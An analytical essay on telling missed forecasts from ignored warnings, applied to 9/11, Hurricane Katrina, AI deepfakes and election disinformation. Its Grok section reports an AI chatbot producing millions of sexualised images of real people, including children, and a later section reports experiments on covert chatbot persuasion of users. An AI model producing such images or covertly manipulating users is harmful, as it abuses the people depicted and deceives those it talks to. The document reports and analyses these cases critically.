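# Failures of foresight and failures of response in preparing for AI risks

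## How to tell a missed forecast from an ignored one

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm when people misuse it, when a system behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and sometimes when it works as designed. Preparing for such harm means having safeguards ready before it happens, such as a law, a test that a model must pass before release, or a team that follows up reports of abuse. Most safeguards take months or years to build. Because of this lead time, somebody has to decide whether to build one while the harm is still only a forecast. A forecast is a statement made beforehand that an event will happen, or how likely it is, specific enough for others to check later. A forecast, or an early sign of harm, becomes a warning when someone passes it to a person who could act on it.

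When harm arrives and nobody is ready, the cause is usually a failure of foresight or a failure of response. In a failure of foresight, no credible and specific forecast was available in time. In a failure of response, a credible forecast reached people who could have taken worthwhile action, but they did too little or acted too late. An institution that had no warning needs better forecasting, while one that failed to act on a forecast would gain little from a more accurate one and needs a better way of turning forecasts into action.

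### Two inquiries

The contrast is clearest in the findings of two American investigations. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission concluded that the most important failure "was one of imagination". The House Select Committee on Hurricane Katrina alluded to that finding in the title of its 2006 report, *A Failure of Initiative*. The committee accepted the Commission's verdict on 9/11 but argued that the failure in New Orleans was one of initiative.

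Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast in August 2005, and more than 1,500 people died, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). The officials in charge had forecasts of the disaster. The House Select Committee on Hurricane Katrina noted that experts had predicted such a disaster in theory for many years, and that forecasters had predicted this storm "with startling accuracy for five days". Louisiana's governor and the mayor of New Orleans had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall but delayed a mandatory evacuation order until 19 hours before it. Officials had also rehearsed for such a storm in an exercise about a fictional Hurricane Pam, but had put only some of its lessons into practice. *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise* (Irons, 2006) cites a Houston newspaper article from December 2001. Earlier that year, the Federal Emergency Management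 Agency (FEMA) had ranked a New Orleans hurricane among the three most likely and most catastrophic disasters facing the country. Scientists told the newspaper that such a storm would strand 250,000 people or more and probably kill one in ten of those left behind.

Before September 11, by contrast, officials had thought of suicide hijackings but given the idea little weight, according to *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. In August 1999 intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a suicide hijacking among a few scenarios. They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wrote no assessment of possible hijackings. Two years later agents arrested a man who had behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school, and senior CIA officials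 heard about it in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The news had no effect on warnings of an attack, because nobody had decided beforehand to watch for extremists taking flying lessons.

Neither body claimed that the two kinds of failure were fully separate. The commissioners named failures of policy, capabilities and management as well as imagination, and the House committee saw "a nexus" between imagination and initiative because both depend on good information. The committee also conceded that no one had anticipated how much Katrina would destroy, "even though many could and should have". *The Red Pill*, an SSRC essay on disaster policy after Katrina, draws the contrast more carefully. It says that attacks with airliners may well have been foreseeable but came as a surprise on the day, while the hurricane allowed days of warning.

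### Signals, surprises and the gap after a warning

The commissioners drew on the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who examined in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) why the Japanese attack of December 1941 caught the United States unprepared. American officials had excellent intelligence that an attack was coming, but they thought Southeast Asia was the most likely target. Intercepted messages that showed Japanese interest in Hawaii stood out only later. Wohlstetter explained this with a distinction from communications engineering between signals, the evidence that points to the coming event, and noise, the mass of irrelevant or contradictory material around it. Anyone can pick out the signals after the event, but she wrote that beforehand a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

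On this account, collecting more information can make things worse because it also adds noise. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator before 9/11, made a similar point to the 9/11 Commission. He testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, stretched the word "surprise" to cover a good deal more than ignorance. In the passage that opens SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Schelling includes dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, plain procrastination, and decisions that drag on through internal disagreement. People also fail to rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too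 late. Most of that list describes failures of response. (Some institutions try to get round the wait for certainty with a trigger, a condition they fix in advance that obliges someone to act.)

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Pate-Cornell, 2015) models an analyst's choice between alerting a decision-maker now and waiting for more information, and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. The analyst updates the probabilities of the possible scenarios as evidence comes in, allowing for correlated signals being weaker evidence than they seem. She then weighs a false alarm against a missed attack, and both against the time a response would need. In this model, staying silent can be a sound choice even when an attack follows.

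The business scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins coined the term "predictable surprise". Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* defines it as an event that catches an organisation off guard although its leaders already had all the information they needed to anticipate it. To avoid one, an organisation has to recognise the threat, give it priority over other business, and mobilise the people and money to stop it. Istari's *Predictable Surprises*, a summary of their work for companies, points out that a failure at any step leaves the organisation exposed. Separating the steps makes the vague charge of "ignoring a warning" more specific. For example, an agency can recognise a danger and still never give it priority, because of limited attention or weak incentives.

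Scholars of war have met the same difficulty. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, George and Holl (1997) studied attempts to head off crises before they turn violent. They observed that no specialist disputes that prevention needs early warning. Later writers took up their phrase "warning-response gap" to describe the gap between having a warning and acting on it. Much of the work on early-warning systems assumed that accurate forecasts would lead more or less directly to prompt action. By the mid-2000s, forecasts of political instability had become markedly more accurate, but the people who built the systems still complained that decision-makers made too little use of them. The builders were not neutral judges of their own work, but their experience is a reason to doubt that accuracy alone leads to action.

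### Five questions

Cases are easy to misclassify by eye. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary on AI regulation, divides historical cases into failures of detection and failures of action. It counts the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's self-replicating program that halted about a tenth of the early internet in under 24 hours, as a failure of detection. That seems right, since no agency was watching for such a program. But it puts Covid-19 under the same heading, even though it reports that there were early warning signs, that key governments hesitated, and that the World Health Organization called February 2020 "a lost month". Because governments had the warning and hesitated, this looks more like a failure of response.

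A more reliable way is to put five questions to each case, in order, and stop at the first "no":

1. Was there a specific forecast on record beforehand?
2. Did it reach someone with the authority to act?
3. Was it credible at the time, among the competing warnings?
4. Was worthwhile action available?
5. Did the people with authority do enough, in time?

If nobody recorded a specific forecast, the failure is one of foresight. It is also one of foresight if the forecast never reached anyone with authority, or reached them with so little evidence that a sensible official would have ranked it below many others. In those cases the institution had no credible forecast to use, though the remedy may be a better channel or better evidence rather than better forecasting. If officials had a credible forecast but no worthwhile way to act on it, they did not fail at that point, although somebody may have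 neglected to develop an option years earlier. If officials had both a credible forecast and a worthwhile option but did too little, the failure is one of response.

For the evacuation of New Orleans, the answer to every question but the last is yes. The forecast was public and specific about place and time. It reached the governor, the mayor and the president, who declared a federal emergency two days before landfall. Officials had few competing warnings to consider, since only one hurricane was heading for the city. They already had the power to order an evacuation, and the House Select Committee on Hurricane Katrina found that the general evacuations that did take place went relatively well. The answer to the last question is no because the order came late.

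The levees need a separate answer because five days' notice is enough to move people but not to rebuild a levee, so the relevant forecasts are those made decades earlier. Congress had authorised the levees in 1965 for a Category 3 storm, weaker than the Category 4 or 5 hurricane that forecasters were predicting two days out. Governor Kathleen Blanco said afterwards that no one had predicted that the levees would fail as they did. Irons disputes this, saying that the Army Corps of Engineers had known since the early 1980s that the levees might break, not just overflow. If Irons is right, this was also a failure of response, but one spread over twenty years and many officials. The verdict on a single disaster can therefore depend on which safeguard and whose decision is being judged.

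Bazerman and Watkins class 9/11 as a predictable surprise, while the 9/11 Commission emphasized a failure of imagination. Bazerman argues that the government knew militants were willing to die, that terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and that the hijackers of an Air France plane in 1994 had tried to turn it into a missile aimed at the Eiffel Tower. It also knew that airport screening was lax, and any frequent flyer knew how easy it was to carry a small knife aboard. Bazerman grants that no one knew, and arguably no one could have known, that terrorists would use four airliners to attack New York and Washington. But Bazerman thinks not knowing these details doesn't matter, because the weakness in airline security was plain and needed urgent repair.

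A workable rule is to call a forecast ignored only if it was specific enough to choose a safeguard by. FEMA's 2001 list of the three worst disasters included a terrorist attack on New York City, which was correct but gave no one a reason to do anything in particular to an aircraft. By contrast, the finding that screeners missed weapons pointed directly to a remedy, and a presidential commission under Al Gore had drawn attention to lax screening after an airliner crash in 1996. Bazerman therefore has a fair case that screening was a failure of response. The case is weaker for hardened cockpit doors, because the argument for them depended on imagining a hijacker who wanted to fly the plane, and the Gore commission's report did not mention suicide hijackings. The 9/11 Commission listed such doors among the changes that a serious study of that scenario could have suggested, but no one had done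 that study.

The Commission regarded imagination as something agencies could make routine. After Pearl Harbor, intelligence services developed a procedure for guarding against surprise attack: think through how an enemy might strike, work out which signs would reveal the plan, collect information on those signs, and build defences against the worst possibilities. Analysts applied it to the Soviet Union for decades. Apart from work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the Commission found no evidence that anyone had applied it regularly to al Qaeda. A failure of foresight can therefore result from an agency not using a procedure it already has.

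### When acting is worthwhile

Plenty of credible forecasts do not justify the cost of acting on them, and whether one does is partly arithmetic. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody takes precautions, L the loss if it happens, r the share of that loss a safeguard would prevent, and C the safeguard's cost. Without the safeguard the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to p × L × (1 − r), and someone has to pay C. The safeguard is the cheaper course when

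p × L × r > C.

A $100 million safeguard that would prevent 40% of a $10 billion harm would save $4 billion if the harm occurred. If the probability of the harm is 5%, the expected saving is $200 million, so the safeguard is worth its cost. At 2%, the expected saving is only $80 million, so it is not. The break-even probability is 2.5%, which is the cost of the safeguard divided by the loss it would prevent ($100 million ÷ $4 billion).

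If a precaution is worth taking at a 5% chance of disaster but not at 2%, an official who received a 2% forecast and did nothing made a defensible decision, even if the disaster happens. An official who did nothing about a 5% forecast made a mistake, although nineteen times in twenty no disaster happens and nobody finds out.

Time affects the break-even calculation in two ways. First, the probability has to cover the whole life of the safeguard. In 1965, planners designed New Orleans's levees for a storm they expected once every 200 to 300 years. At the midpoint of 250 years, the chance of that storm is 0.4% in any one year but nearly 10% over 25 years, and a levee lasts at least that long. Second, delay reduces r, the share of the loss prevented. If waiting a year cut r from 40% to 20%, the break-even probability would double from 2.5% to 5%, so a 4% forecast would justify acting now but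 not next year. Waiting may still be right when it does little harm and the evidence will soon improve, which is the analyst's dilemma in Blum and Pate-Cornell's model.

The formula is least helpful for the largest harms. If L rises to $1 trillion and the other inputs stay the same, the break-even probability drops to 0.025%. At that scale the answer depends on whether the risk is 0.02% or 0.03%, and nobody can reliably tell those apart. The inputs are also harder to agree on than they appear in the worked example. C has to include any harm the precaution does, and people who would bear the cost tend to see it as larger than people who would bear the loss do.

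### Judging after the event

Everyone who applies the five questions to a disaster already knows how it ended, and that knowledge distorts judgment. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Students read a short account of an 1814 war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, obscure enough that they were unlikely to know the result. One group read only the account, which allowed four possible outcomes. Four other groups also read that one of these outcomes had occurred, a different one for each group. All the students then estimated from the account how probable each outcome had been.

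| Outcome | Estimate by students who knew no outcome | Estimate by students who believed this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students who read the same passage but believed different outcomes each thought it had pointed to theirs, though at most one of the outcomes can have been real. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have if they hadn't read it, and they still gave it too high a probability. This tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known is called hindsight bias.

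The effect is large enough to change verdicts. If a disaster makes people remember a 2% risk as 4%, a decision that was reasonable on the figures above now looks negligent, because 4% is above the 2.5% threshold. The test therefore begins with a recorded forecast. A dated document that states a probability is better evidence than any number of officials' recollections of having been uneasy. The 9/11 Commission similarly cautioned itself, asking whether the insights that now seem obvious "would really have been meaningful at the time".

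Even written records need careful reading, as Bazerman's claim about the 1994 Air France hijackers shows. The Commission thought the hijackers most likely meant to blow up the plane over Paris and only possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower, but the Eiffel Tower version became much easier to believe after September 2001. Hindsight bias is not a general excuse, however. Irons recalls that after Katrina some officials dismissed their critics as Monday-morning quarterbacks, but forecasts dated before the storm support the critics without relying on hindsight.

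### False alarms and successful precautions

A false alarm is a forecast of harm that does not occur, for reasons other than the precautions taken. A successful precaution also leaves no harm to see, so the forecast that prompted it looks mistaken and people may conclude that the expense was wasted, a problem known as the prevention paradox.

The ozone layer shows how a correct warning could be mistaken for a false alarm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland hypothesized that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The Option Space recounts that industry lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years, until scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later and have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels. They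 could act quickly because the United Nations already had a body to negotiate through and the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes. Someone who knew only that the worst damage never came might think the 1974 warning was a false alarm. Telling a correct warning from a false alarm takes evidence other than the outcome: a well-understood mechanism, measurements taken before the precaution, or a comparison with people who took no precautions.

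Both ideas affect what we can conclude from a collection of disasters. Suppose ten disasters occur over some period and investigators find a specific earlier warning for nine of them. That 90% is the share of disasters that had warnings, but an official deciding whether to act on a warning needs to know the share of warnings that are followed by disasters. If the same sources issued 300 warnings in that period, nine came true, or 3%. If they issued 900, the figure is 1%. With the $100 million safeguard above, acting on every warning would save money in the first case and lose money in the second, even though the list of disasters is the same in both.

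Counting the harms that precautions prevented raises the estimate of a source's reliability. If six more of the 300 warnings described harms that somebody then prevented, the sources were right fifteen times, and their reliability was 5% instead of 3%. Leaving out averted harms makes forecasters look worse than they are, and leaving out false alarms makes them look better, so a fair judgment of any source has to include both. Schelling, in a line that Bazerman quotes, offered a caution for officials tired of false alarms: no scientific principle guarantees that alarming possibilities will all "prove to be benign upon further investigation".

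## Deepfakes in sexual abuse and in elections

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that software has altered or created so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Soon after the technology appeared, experts predicted that people would use it to make sexual images of women without their consent and to sway elections. The sexual abuse grew much as the experts expected, and most of the rules against it came years late. The disruption that many people feared in the 2024 elections did not come, although governments and companies had taken precautions.

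### What was on record by 2019

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who opened a forum in November 2017 for swapping the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. On 11 December, the news site Motherboard published *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked* (Cole, 2017), which described one such video that used the face of the actress Gal Gadot. Cole warned that it would soon be "trivially easy to fabricate believable videos" of anyone. Reddit closed the forum two months later.

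The first thorough analysis was *Deep Fakes*, a paper by two American law professors dated 14 July 2018 (Chesney and Citron, 2018). The professors thought user-friendly tools would reach ordinary people whatever anyone did to stop them, because making a deepfake takes only know-how and data. Governments can keep a dangerous technology in few hands when it needs something scarce and tangible, such as enriched uranium. The professors expected most victims of fake sex videos to be women, as with cyberstalking. They also gave an early example of a victim who was not famous. A user of the chat service Discord had made a video of a girl he knew from high school, using about 380 photos from her social media accounts.

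In September 2019 the Amsterdam company Deeptrace published *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), which found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 84% more than the 7,964 the company had counted seven months earlier. Pornography made up 96% of them, and on the leading pornographic deepfake sites every person depicted was a woman. The report predicted that the market would keep growing "unless decisive action is taken". Deeptrace sold deepfake detection, so it had an interest in alarming its readers, but it also published its counting method.

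The same report describes DeepNude, an app that went on sale in June 2019. It took 30 seconds to turn a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude, and the full version cost $50. After Motherboard wrote about it, so many people tried to download it that its servers failed. Its creators withdrew it within days, but other people repackaged the software and shared it, and the creators sold the original to an anonymous buyer after listing it for $30,000. Ajder and colleagues expected the software to keep spreading.

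The report found that 99% of the people in the pornographic videos it analysed worked in entertainment. This might have given legislators a reason to wait, but a much weaker one given DeepNude, which needed only one photo and could use a picture of any woman. Some legislators acted at once. In October 2019, Tech Brew (2019) reported that California had just given people the right to sue anyone who made pornographic deepfakes of them, and that Virginia had extended its ban on non-consensual pornography to include deepfakes.

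### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly on X. People had to seek out DeepNude and its successors, but Grok was already part of a large social network, where other users could see its images immediately.

The researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times (2026) counted 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of them sexualised women, or about 8,300 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number of sexualised images at three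 million over eleven days, or about 11,400 an hour. Its figure is the highest partly because it includes images of men and children.

The Center's estimate is the one that people quote most. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center took a sample of 20,000 images, used an AI tool to class 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made, to get a total of about 3 million. If the sample was random, chance alone would move the total by only about 30,000 either way. The larger doubt is over what the images were. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not look at users' prompts, so its total mixes altered photos of real people with pictures that Grok invented from text. The Center also estimated that 23,000 of the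 images showed children. That implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance could move this figure by a fifth in either direction. Even at 6,700 images an hour, the lowest of the three counts, Grok would have needed little more than two hours to match the number of deepfake videos that Deeptrace found on the whole English-language internet in 2019.

Musk at first joined in, replying "perfect" when Grok put him in a bikini (Masnick, 2026, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*). He warned only later that people who made illegal images would "suffer consequences". On 9 January xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying customers, which Engadget described as turning the problem into a premium feature. Five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people.

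Governments reacted within days. Geopolitical Monitor lists bans on Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia, a wider inquiry in France, a cease-and-desist letter from California's attorney general and an order from the European Commission that X preserve its internal documents. The company promised to comply where such images were illegal. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation and was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November on plaintiffs who say Grok made naked images from photos taken of them as children.

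### From forecast to binding rule

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime in the United States to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. But its requirements for platforms had not yet taken effect when the Grok images appeared, because the Act gave platforms a year to prepare. Platforms have had to comply since 19 May 2026, according to an announcement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). They must give people a way to report an intimate image shared without their consent, and must remove it, along with any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Commission wrote to 15 large companies, including X, to remind them of the deadline. It also sent warnings to 12 "nudify" websites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026).

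This duty begins only when a victim finds the image and reports it, which works better for a single image posted by a former partner than for an automated source. At the rate Oh measured, Grok would have posted about 320,000 more images in the 48 hours a platform has to deal with one request.

The European Union went further and banned the tools themselves. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include such a ban. The member states and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, two months after the Grok episode (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use in the EU an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

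The ban covers developers who built a system for this purpose, as DeepNude's creators did. It also covers developers who failed to take adequate technical precautions when such images were a "reasonably foreseeable" result of the system's design. This second provision matters most for a general chatbot like Grok, which xAI did not sell as an undressing tool. It also makes foresight a legal duty, since a developer can no longer defend itself by saying that it never intended that use.

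Counting from Chesney and Citron's paper of July 2018, the rules took this long to arrive:

| Date | Rule | Time since the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | California lets victims sue the makers of pornographic deepfakes | 1 year 3 months |
| May 2025 | US federal law makes it a crime to publish them | 6 years 10 months |
| 19 May 2026 | US platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | 7 years 10 months |
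| 2 December 2026 | The EU bans AI systems that make them | 8 years 4 months |

The EU ban applied almost nine years after Cole's article and just over seven years after Deeptrace's report. Only about nine months of that time came after the decision in March 2026. From either starting point, most of the delay came before anyone with the power to propose a ban had decided to have one.

This was a failure of response, judged by the five questions in the previous section. The forecasts were specific and dated, and legislators in at least two American states had heard and believed them by 2019. Worthwhile action was also possible, most obviously for xAI, which restricted the undressing of real people about three weeks after the trend began. That safeguard needed only days or weeks of lead time, and nothing suggests that xAI could not have added it before release.

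Lawmakers are harder to judge, because they had reasons to hesitate. Some EU member states worried about the timetable. In a Council of the EU document, Finland opposed adding any new prohibition to the amendments because it could delay the rest, while Ireland supported the ban. In the United States, free speech law limits what a legislature can do. Minnesota has passed a ban on nudification, and xAI has sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the company but thinks the law is so broad that it is probably unconstitutional.

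A better law might also have achieved less than its supporters hoped. On the day the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Together the ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is too short to judge a ban, and the European Commission had already asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. But Chesney and Citron had predicted in 2018 that nobody could contain the technology, and the sites are evidence for that prediction. An earlier ban would probably have done more to restrain a large company with offices and revenue in Europe than an anonymous website.

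Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, questions whether Europe needed a new law. The Digital Services Act already required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and she argues that this should have helped to prevent the Grok episode. If she is right, the EU mainly failed to enforce the law it already had, and measuring that failure by the years until a new rule understates it.

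### What people expected of the 2024 elections

The forecast about elections is as old as the one about sexual abuse. Chesney and Citron wrote in 2018 that a well-timed fake was "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". They argued that an election is short and nobody can reverse its result, so a convincing fake released the day before might sway voters before the victim could disprove it. They pointed to the French election of 2017, when Russian hackers leaked a mixture of real and doctored documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. The operation failed partly because journalists and Macron's staff had enough time to expose the forgeries.

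By 2024, when many countries held national elections, such warnings were widespread. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and said AI was making them worse. In August, the Berkeley computer scientist Hany Farid wrote in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024) that AI misinformation would "definitely impact" the vote, though he could not tell by how much. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reported that six weeks before the US election, more than half of Americans said they were extremely or very concerned about AI misinformation.

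Few of these statements were specific enough to check. Almost any result would be consistent with Farid's, since he gave no size for the effect, and Chesney and Citron set no date. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, made the forecast that was easiest to check, which was also the most modest. He told Deeptrace in 2019 that it was only a matter of time before somebody used a deepfake to try to manipulate an election. This happened in January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, fined the man responsible $6 million.

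The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were among the researchers who had predicted that little would happen. They argued that the hard part of misleading voters had always been getting false content to people who would believe it, rather than making it, and that AI did not make reaching those people any easier.

After the American vote, Kapoor and Narayanan tested their view against 78 cases that WIRED had collected from elections around the world. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reports that nobody had meant to deceive in 39 of them. One Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars without AI. A voice impersonator, for example, could have recorded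 the Biden call.

They also compared deepfakes with "cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing. In one such video, someone had cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Among the false claims about the American election that the News Literacy Project documented, cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one.

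These numbers are incomplete because WIRED's database contains only the cases that somebody noticed, so it misses fakes that passed as real or circulated in private messages. Kapoor and Narayanan were also assessing their own forecast. Brookings accepts that the worst predictions did not come true but says there is too little data to conclude that AI had no effect. It criticises both the alarm before the vote and the confident dismissals after it.

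### A false alarm or a successful precaution

The feared disruption did not appear, but people had also taken precautions against it. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and X, signed a voluntary accord to work on detecting and labelling deceptive AI content about elections. In the last weeks of the American election campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the election. According to the R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*, twenty American states had laws on AI-generated election misinformation, fifteen of them passed in 2024. If those measures worked, the lack of disruption is an example of the prevention paradox and is weak evidence against the forecast.

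Some evidence supports that reading. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to use AI openly, or to promote somebody rather than attack a rival, because they wanted to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. A deterrent would work on those motives. The new laws may have strengthened them, but people already feared lawsuits and scandals before there were any rules about deepfakes.

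There is also evidence against crediting the state laws and the Munich accord for the lack of disruption. People had voiced very similar fears before the American election of 2020, when at most five of those twenty states had a law and there was no accord, and the disruption did not come then either. The comparison is imperfect because the tools of 2020 were much weaker. Most of the state laws were also mild, usually requiring a label, and a federal judge had suspended one of California's stricter measures. Almost all of the laws protected candidates and did not cover lies about the voting process, although the New Hampshire call was an attempt to keep people from voting.

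The third and best comparison is with cheap fakes, which are made without AI. The precautions of 2024 were mostly about AI, so propagandists could still splice a video or hire an actor. If convincing fakes could swing elections and only the precautions were holding them back, propagandists should have switched to these older methods and done serious damage. They used them far more often than AI, but none of those fakes caused the kind of breakdown that people feared from deepfakes. This suggests that something other than the supply of fakes limited the harm.

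The forecast of serious disruption in 2024 was mostly a false alarm, though the precautions probably helped a little to prevent it. Chesney and Citron's claim that a fake will eventually tip an election may still come true.

### Persuasion and the 2026 midterms

The argument from cheap fakes applies only to fixed content, such as a video or a recorded call, which AI produces a little more cheaply than people already could. It does not cover a chatbot that argues with each voter individually, because the older method, sending a person to the voter's door, costs more.

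Two experiments measured how persuasive such conversations can be. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised almost three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot subtly argued against the user's opinion of it. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by about one percentage point, whereas one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade moved it by 21 points.

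The large effect depends on a person being willing to sit through an argument, which is similar to Kapoor and Narayanan's point about finding an audience. Both results are still a reason not to assume that the verdict on 2024 applies to later elections. An opinion about one policy is easier to change than a vote, and an effect measured just after a conversation may fade by polling day. But some elections are decided by less than one percentage point, and a company that runs a popular chatbot can reach more people than any campaign's volunteers.

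Deepfakes had become more common in politics. The American Prospect's *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026), published in April before the November midterms, found that most state laws still required only disclosure. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told the magazine that legislators would always be "addressing yesterday's problems". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted the platforms to renew the election commitments they had made in 2024. A count of midterm deepfakes modelled on the 2024 study would be a harder test of Kapoor and Narayanan's view, because the tools had improved over two years and far more people were familiar with them.

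### Where the attention went

People working on deepfakes complained early that the public was worrying about the wrong harm. Henry Ajder of Deeptrace told Tech Times (2019) that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud", while many people forgot the pornography already hurting women. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from the Knight Institute, similarly warns that a preoccupation with elections can divert attention from generative AI's other harms.

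The complaint is fair about public debate but less so about state legislatures, which evidently dealt with both subjects. California passed its election law and its pornography law in the same week of 2019. By the spring of 2026 almost every state had criminal rules on deepfakes, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Congress, the EU and the companies responded slowly, but this evidence is not enough to show that worry about elections slowed them.

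The stronger version of the complaint is about the choice of safeguard. Someone who worries about deceived voters will want labels, because viewers are less likely to believe a video they know is fake. But a label does almost nothing for a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her, because the humiliation is much the same even if they all know it is fake. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, made this point when the EU ban took effect, saying that being transparent about such images was "not nearly enough". A government that thought of deepfakes mainly as a form of deception could therefore pass a law about them without helping most of the victims.

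Even so, preparing for the election threat was not a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that overturning a national election would do $100 billion of harm, and that a set of precautions would cut that harm by a tenth and cost $50 million. By the formula in the previous section, the precautions are worth their cost if the chance of the harm is above 0.5%. In early 2024, voice cloning was cheap and a robocall had already imitated the president's voice, so an official could reasonably have put the chance higher than that. Some of the most useful measures also cost very little. The FCC had rules against deceptive robocalls before anyone used AI to make one, and it only had to enforce them.

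Any assessment of precautions against deepfakes should count the harm caused by alarm about them. In late 2018 the president of Gabon, Ali Bongo, had been out of public view for months. When his government released a video of him, many people decided it was a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as evidence that something was wrong with him. Ajder and colleagues report that forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, and the government said he had had a stroke. Chesney and Citron had foreseen a related problem they called the "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss a real recording because people know that any recording might be fake. Officials who warn voters about deepfakes in general terms add to that doubt. Exposing a particular fake, as Macron's campaign did in 2017, does less harm.

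## Chatbots and delusions

Many people predicted the harm from deepfakes, and some legislators had listened by 2019. In contrast, one psychiatrist predicted in a specialist journal that chatbots could feed delusions, and the forecast attracted little attention for almost two years. A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite evidence against it. It is a common symptom of psychosis, in which a person loses contact with reality.

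### From guesswork to cases

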